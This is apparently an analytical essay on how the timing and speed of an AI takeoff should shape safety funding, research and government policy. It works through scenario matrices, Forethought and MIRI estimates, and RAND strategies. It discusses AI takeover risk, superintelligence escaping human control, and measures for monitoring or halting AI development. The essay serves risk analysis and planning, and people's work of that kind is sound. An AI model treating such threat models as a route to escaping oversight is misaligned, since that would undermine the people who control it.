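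This combination gives people the longest period of using very capable AI in the near future, which changes how funders should spend. When Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, more than 80% of its grant money went to salaries. She suggested that within a few years most of it might go to computing instead, once AI is better than most of the people the grants support. A funder can run as many equally skilled copies of an AI as it can afford, without having to find and train them. Money saved for takeoff could therefore do a lot of good if takeoff lasts four years, but might achieve little if it lasts only a few months.

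Years of AI help are less useful if the AI can do only some of the work. Cotra expects AI to be better at machine learning research than at negotiation, policy or moral philosophy. In the worst case, it would be extremely good at improving AI and bad at everything else, even safety research. A gradual takeoff gives developers time to use some of the automated research to fill these gaps.

Outreach to students would still mostly come too late. Someone who starts university in 2027 would graduate around 2031, in the middle of takeoff, and have to compete with AI systems that do research. A book might do better, since Ord estimates that one takes about five years to go from an idea to real influence. A book begun now could reach politicians and voters while they still have decisions to make.

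### Late and gradual

Forethought thinks the US will probably still lead in 2035, with a substantial chance that China will have overtaken it. It expects the two to be about equally likely to lead in 2045. A late takeoff is more likely to depend on chip production, which China may be able to expand faster. Ord adds that by 2035 China will have had 13 years since the first American export controls to build its own chip industry, and may have invaded Taiwan.

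The leading companies could also be different. The 2022 article by simeon_c ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely to build AGI before 2030 and didn't mention Anthropic. Anthropic was one of the leaders within four years, so such rankings are unlikely to be much use for predicting who will lead in 2040.

If timelines are long and takeoff is slow, people would have many years of warning, governments would have long experience of using AI, and human-level AI could help with safety for much of takeoff. Student outreach would have time to produce results. So would building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which takes years and is more useful if Chinese labs might lead.

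Such projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, the community would be 2 to 6 times as large after 8 years and 6 to 55 times after 18.

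The greater danger is that a plan goes out of date. A safety plan written for the models of 2026, a friendship with a current lab leader or an investment in today's leading companies could be worth little by 2040. Ord therefore suggests spending less time on daily AI news and being less willing to compromise one's values to please the people now running companies and governments. He also warns against making predictions that would discredit the people who made them if AI took longer to arrive.

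### Late and sudden

If AGI has to wait for a missing idea, it is very hard to predict who will build it. On Byrnes's view, it could be a small group with a few graphics chips, or whichever company or government has the most chips when the idea becomes public.

People would have plenty of time to prepare but perhaps no clear warning before takeoff, and by then, as Sandberg feared, few might still be taking precautions. A safety team at one of today's labs might no longer exist, so an institution that can outlast the lab would have to preserve its work. A regulator with permanent funding, technical staff and the legal power to act within days would be much more useful than a plan to pass a law once the danger is obvious.

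Existing AI could help with safety research for a decade or more before takeoff, but researchers might have only a few months with the new kind of AI. What they learned from language models might not apply to it. Forethought notes that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn much about human values from human writing. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error would lack that advantage. Research on making very different kinds of AI safe is therefore most valuable here, but it is hard to do well before anyone knows what the new AI will be like. A fund that waits for takeoff before buying AI labor would have the same problem as in an early, fast takeoff.

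### How the link changes a plan's chances

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI arrives early and a 50% chance that takeoff is fast. The chance of each combination also depends on how arrival and takeoff speed are linked. If they are independent, the chance of an early, fast takeoff is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. It could be 42% if an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, or 18% if it makes one less likely.

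| | Early arrival makes fast takeoff more likely | Independent | Early arrival makes fast takeoff less likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early and fast | 42% | 30% | 18% |
| Early and gradual | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Late and gradual | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| Late and sudden | 8% | 20% | 32% |

In every column, the two early rows add up to 60% and the two fast rows to 50%. The link between timelines and takeoff speed therefore doesn't matter for a plan that works equally well after any early arrival, or in any fast takeoff, but it matters a lot for one that needs a particular combination. A ready-made plan that is useful only in an early, fast takeoff has a 42% chance of being needed in the left column and 18% in the right. For a regulator designed for a late, fast takeoff, the chances are 8% and 32%.

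Ord's five-year book would come too late only if takeoff is both early and fast. The chance that it comes in time is therefore 58%, 70% or 82%, depending on how timelines and takeoff speed are linked, even though the forecaster's timelines are the same in all three cases.

The best plan can change too. Suppose a funder can either pay for ready-made safety plans, which do 10 units of good in an early, fast takeoff, or save the money to buy AI labor, which does 12 units in an early, gradual one. To keep the example simple, neither does any good otherwise. The expected good is the chance of the combination multiplied by the good done:

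| | Early arrival makes fast takeoff more likely | Independent | Early arrival makes fast takeoff less likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made plans | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Money saved for AI labor | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Most inputs to the forecasting models favor the left column, where ready-made plans are nearly twice as good. Preparing only for a medium amount of time is also riskier in that column, because the combinations with the least and the most time before superintelligence together have a 74% chance, compared with 26% in the right column.

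### Forethought's estimates of leverage

The 10 and 12 units in this example are measures of leverage, the good an action does if a given world turns out to be the real one. People often say that work aimed at short timelines has the most leverage, because fewer people will have time to help and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points but think they leave out how good the future would be if people did prevent a takeover. They separate two ways of doing good:

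Good from preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

Good from improving the future = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes power, and efforts to improve the future, for example by making such a coup less likely, achieve nothing if AI takes over first.

To estimate the value of a future without takeover, they multiply the chances of avoiding four other failures. The result is on a scale from 0, the value of the future after an AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. These are Taylor's figures:

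| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 people gaining nearly all power is avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Other global catastrophes are avoided | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People reflect and cooperate well enough | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The note gives 0.14 for 2045, but the four chances multiply to 0.16. MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values and gets 0.044 for 2027, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045. Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that the future is worth the most in the 2035 scenario, about 30% more than in 2027 for Taylor and about 50% more for MacAskill. The 2027 scenario is worth less mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because China is more likely to lead.

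So a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, and so should focus on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because new organizations need time to grow and there may be a long period when money can buy human-level AI labor. They tentatively advise people trying to improve the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk to focus on longer timelines, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in those scenarios.

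The expected value of work on a scenario depends on the scenario's probability as well as on leverage. If the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, an equal cut in takeover risk does more expected good in 2027, even if the future is worth 50% more in 2035. METR's assessment, published ten months after the note, led many forecasters to think the 2027 scenario more likely, so the case for early work is stronger now even if the leverage estimates are right.

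### If later doesn't mean slower

Taylor and MacAskill's results depend partly on later takeoffs being slower, and look quite different if a late takeoff could be sudden.

Taylor estimates that if the US dominates, the risk of a coup there is 22% in the 2027 scenario and 10% in the 2035 one, partly because takeoff is slower in 2035. Suppose takeoff speed explains this whole difference, and also why people with good values are more likely to have power in 2035. With Taylor's other figures unchanged, a sudden takeoff in 2035 would lead to a future worth about 0.22, barely more than the 0.21 in the original 2027 scenario. A gradual takeoff in 2027 would lead to one worth about 0.27, the same as in the original 2035 scenario.

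This exaggerates the effect of speed, since Taylor also thinks the world would be better prepared by 2035. But it suggests that much of the 30% advantage could come from a gradual takeoff rather than the later date. The lower value in 2045 depends less on takeoff speed, because it comes mostly from China's greater chance of leading.

The advice to funders also assumes that a later takeoff would be slower. If takeoff is late and sudden, funders would have years to build organizations but no long period in which to buy human-level AI labor. If it is early and gradual, that period could begin within a few years, so funders should keep some money ready for it now. The advice to researchers depends less on this assumption, because few people can do expert safety work at short notice, however long takeoff lasts. That advice is weaker if takeoff is early and gradual, since governments and companies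 would then have time to put many more people to work on the problem.

The recommendation to improve the future on long timelines depends on more than takeoff speed. By 2045, people would have had more time to study AI safety and more money to spend on it, whether or not takeoff was gradual. But a sudden takeoff based on an unfamiliar kind of AI could raise the risk of a takeover enough to outweigh these advantages.

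Taylor and MacAskill put little weight on their own numbers. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made the future look best on short timelines. The recalculation above shows that changing one assumption nearly removes the difference Taylor finds between 2027 and 2035. Their distinction between the two ways of doing good is more useful than the ranking of dates.

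### Work that helps in several combinations

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests acting as if AI will arrive around the date by which one gives it a 30% chance of having arrived. One reason is that people who prepare for an early arrival can change plans if AI is late, while people who prepare for a late one can't get the time back. But some work can't be rushed at the end, so some people should start it now. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. He made this guess in March, when he gave AI a one-in-five chance of transforming the world within five years. A higher chance would favor work that pays off sooner.

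People can divide the work according to their current positions. Delaney thinks staff at leading labs and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Short-timeline research also trains people who can work on other problems if AI takes longer. Work on US government policy is useful across nearly all timelines.

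Better information about AI progress would help people tell which combination they are in. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), Cotra proposes that labs publish their best internal test scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, so that they can't keep a much stronger model secret until its release. She also wants them to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, and how many high-level decisions they leave to it. These disclosures would give early warning of any takeoff at a large lab, though they could miss a small group with a new kind of AI.

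Labs could also raise the share of AI labor that goes to safety a little at a time. Cotra thinks large companies find sudden changes difficult, so a lab that already devotes much of its AI labor to safety would have less to change in a fast takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, the safety research would build up over years.

Some preparations have to come before takeoff, whether it is fast or slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence, because some problems arise before it exists. Agreements to share power after AGI are much easier to make while nobody knows who will win. Cotra adds that an idea such as a US–China treaty may take years to become familiar enough for politicians to consider. She also wants governments to remove rules that slow their own use of AI, since otherwise regulators will be much slower than the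 companies they regulate.

Physical defenses such as stockpiles, spare vaccine capacity and systems for detecting new diseases are the clearest example of measures that would help in all four combinations. AI could make it easier to design a dangerous virus before it is good at running the factories that make masks and vaccines. These defenses would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

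## What a two-by-two matrix of timelines and takeoff leaves out

For most plans, it matters where a planner draws the line between early and late timelines. If the line is at the end of 2030, arrival dates of December 2030 and January 2031 fall in different rows, while 2027 and December 2030 share one. The line's position doesn't matter for spare vaccine capacity, which is useful in all four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed.

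A two-by-two matrix has no category for takeoffs of intermediate length. Estimates of 18 months to two years are common, but a takeoff of 18 months is neither clearly fast nor clearly gradual.

### Where the lines fall

Suppose a five-year project starts at the end of 2026 and is useful only if it finishes before superintelligence. A forecaster assigns the made-up probabilities below and treats arrival and takeoff length as independent.

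| AI fully automates AI research | 6-month takeoff (25%) | 18-month takeoff (50%) | 4-year takeoff (25%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2028 (30%) | Too late | Too late | In time |
| End of 2030 (30%) | Too late | In time | In time |
| End of 2034 (40%) | In time | In time | In time |

The project has a 30% chance of coming too late. Someone using only the matrix would assume it fails whenever takeoff is early and fast, and succeeds otherwise. That gives a 45% chance of failure if an 18-month takeoff counts as fast, and 15% if it counts as gradual.

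Both figures are wrong because the project's deadline depends on the arrival time plus the length of takeoff. On a graph of arrival against takeoff length, a diagonal line separates success from failure and cuts through the matrix's boxes. If AI automated AI research in March 2031 and takeoff lasted six months, the project would miss its deadline even though the matrix counts that arrival as "late".

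Some forecasts also cover both the "early" and "late" rows. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. The paper also says it would be only moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away. Classifying that range as either "early" or "late" would discard most of the information in it.

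### Takeoffs that start fast and stall

Two takeoffs of the same length can also differ in how early most of the progress comes. Suppose that AI needs ten doublings of software efficiency to get from full automation to superintelligence. In one world, the first six doublings take two months each, and then a chip shortage slows the last four doublings to nine months each. In another, every doubling takes 4.8 months. Both takeoffs last four years and count as gradual. But after one year, software is 64 times as efficient in the first world and only about six times as efficient in the second. A government that expected to have four years might face most of the danger in the first year.

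Progress could also stop before superintelligence, in which case takeoff would never reach its endpoint and the world would fit none of the four boxes. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, a newsletter article, quotes researchers who expect it to remain hard to predict when AI progress will level off, and at what level of ability. If progress levelled off just above the best human experts, governments might have decades to adapt to AI that was already very dangerous.

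### Opposite actions in the same box

Even a precise forecast of when takeoff starts and ends can leave the best plan open, because the plan also depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Suppose takeoff is early and gradual, lasting from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032. If developers can solve alignment with two more years of AI-assisted research, they should probably keep going and fix problems as they appear, since a long halt would mostly postpone AI's benefits. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, warns that understanding AI well enough to continue safely could take decades. In that case four years is far too short, and governments should stop development near the start of takeoff.

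The number of leading developers matters just as much. Suppose takeoff is early and lasts six months, and one American lab is a year ahead of everyone else. It could stop for three months to fix a serious fault and still be well ahead, so outsiders should press it to stop. If instead six labs in the US and China are within a month of one another, a lab that stopped alone for three months would fall behind the other five without slowing them much. Outsiders should press for a joint limit, and might want the most careful lab to keep going until there is one.

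A lab's lead also depends on how easily others can copy its work. According to *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarizes scenarios on the same question from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain power. In "The New '90s", development is centralized and the US pulls ahead. Neither outcome requires AGI to arrive at a particular time.

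These variables also affect each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between countries and finds that shared dangers, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Rivals could therefore find it easier to negotiate a joint limit if alignment were harder and they recognized the danger.

Regulators may not recognize a takeoff if they can't see what the labs have. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that most insight into new models' strengths and weaknesses is inside the leading labs. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, so a regulator with five-month-old information would have been planning for 1%.

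In a late, gradual takeoff that starts in 2040, if labs publish their best internal results every three months, a government can pass rules that apply only once AI reaches a measured level, and otherwise wait. If labs publish nothing, waiting is much riskier, and the government should send in inspectors or set limits before it has clear evidence of danger. But openness is also risky if it leads the US or China to believe that the other is about to build superintelligence. That country may then fear subjugation, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

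How fast AI spreads through the economy is a separate question from how fast it improves. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes three predictions that people often make together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. The matrix covers only the first two. As a small example of the gap between ability and use, Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job.

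In an early, gradual takeoff, AI might take over half of all office work within a year. The government should then prepare income support and perhaps slow AI's adoption. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games about this kind of disruption to describe what governments would need if economic stability, public trust in institutions and control of the technology might all collapse. But if ministries, courts and hospitals still barely used AI three years into the same takeoff, the government should speed up adoption so that public agencies could keep up with the labs they regulate.

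### Smith's objection

The economics writer Noah Smith is increasingly skeptical that discussions of AI safety should focus on takeoff. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he observes that almost every such discussion he comes across is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively and whether to slow it down first. He describes the evidence on both sides, including a study by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain requires more resources. Smith questions how much depends on whether an explosion happens.

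In his newsletter, Noahpinion, Noah Smith writes that little has changed in daily life "since we entered the intelligence explosion". People still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay, and he sees no major disruption of employment and nothing amazing in productivity. So a surge in AI's abilities doesn't automatically transform the world.

AI could help someone carry out a biological attack even without a fast takeoff. In the introduction to Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, Smith calls the risk of such attacks the most pressing issue facing humanity. With AI's help, a person could design a virus to kill, which natural viruses do only by accident, and Smith thinks plenty of people would be willing to try. AI could become good enough for this before it automates AI research, or without ever doing so, and a planner who watched only for takeoff could miss the danger. *Preparing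 for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other dangers besides AI takeover, including drone swarms and the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and these could arrive at different times.

The best reply is that the speed of AI progress affects all these dangers, including the one Smith worries about most. Chan and colleagues, who weren't answering Smith, argue that an intelligence explosion would squeeze years of progress into months and make AI much harder to oversee and control. Suppose that at today's pace AI is three years from being able to help an amateur design a deadly virus, and that a country needs two years to build its defenses. The defenses would be ready a year early. If AI progressed ten times as fast, it would gain that ability in less than four months, and the defenses would be about 20 months late.

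But Smith has a strong point if AI will have this ability in one year at today's pace, because the defenses take two years to build and would be a year late even without an explosion. Governments should start building them before they know how takeoff will go. Halving the pace of AI would help here too, since it would give the country the two years it needs.

Smith's observation about daily life is weaker evidence, because the economy can look normal until late in a takeoff. He still takes the risks of AI seriously, and argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that skeptics and the Chinese government both need to become properly scared of it.

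### Probabilities, scenarios and open options

A planner could replace the four boxes with a full probability distribution over arrival date and takeoff length. The nine-cell table above is a crude version of this. A finer version would need no line between early and late, and it would work for a project with any deadline. The forecaster would also have to state how arrival date and takeoff length are correlated. But a full distribution needs far more judgements than anyone can make well. Adding four yes-or-no questions, such as whether alignment is hard, to the original matrix already turns four boxes into 64.

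Scenarios avoid this problem by describing a few possibilities in depth. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four, based on how governments respond to advanced AI:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them.
- In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
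- In Light-Touch, private companies continue with little regulation.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

The team at MIRI rates the risks in each:

| Scenario | AI takes control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
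| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team favors a halt but admits that it would be hard to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. Its ratings depend on its view that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the national project much less harshly.

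The matrix describes the conditions in which governments would act out these scenarios, so the two work best together. For example, a national project has to keep its lead, which is much easier in a short takeoff. Threats of sabotage work only if countries can see and reach each other's projects, which is plausible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips. Such threats would fail in Byrnes's version of a late, sudden takeoff, in which one graphics chip is enough.

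A detailed scenario such as *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project developed partly through tabletop exercises, can reveal steps that a broad plan skips. But the more details it has, the less likely all of them are to come true.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy starts from the view that nobody knows which path AI will take. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the RAND paper, which recommends that the US spend money now to keep several strategies available. It describes seven. They include dominating AI development, building superintelligence jointly with China, negotiating a global halt, destroying foreign AI programs if necessary, and simply accelerating. The choice between them depends on five unknowns:

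| Unknown | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defenses | Acceleration makes more sense |
| Can people and AI coexist stably? | Build and use advanced AI | Restrain it or protect people from it |
| Can countries agree on limits? | Cooperate | Limits require coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Dominance may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
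| Can controls on technology stop AI programs? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can press ahead |

For now, RAND recommends that the US make investments that would help under many of the answers: fund safety research, learn to track AI and computing power at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, modernize its security agencies and write emergency plans. Other RAND work has a similar aim. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) looks for "no-regret" steps that make sense under any strategy.

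This approach suits the evidence better than planning for only one box of the matrix, but Clark thinks it would take a lot of money, and compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. The strategy also aims for American advantage, which a Chinese planner would not. Some options undermine others. For example, a government that visibly prepares to destroy foreign AI programs will find it harder to persuade China to build superintelligence jointly.

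### Where the matrix still helps

Keeping options open works only if there is time to choose one, and RAND's five unknowns don't include takeoff length. If negotiating a halt takes two years, that option may be gone before a six-month takeoff starts, while in a four-year takeoff governments could still use it a year or more after AI automates AI research. An emergency plan that officials can carry out in a week remains available in both cases. The matrix shows such differences well, and a planner can go through all four boxes in an afternoon without a forecasting model.

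The matrix also makes people state their assumptions about time. Two officials may agree that the US should build regulatory expertise, then discover that one is counting on ten years and the other on two.

A plan that can fail only by being late needs testing only against the early, fast box. If it would finish in time with AI research automated at the end of 2028 and a six-month takeoff, it would also finish in time for any later arrival or longer takeoff, including the many cases in the middle. A plan that can go out of date also needs testing against a late arrival.
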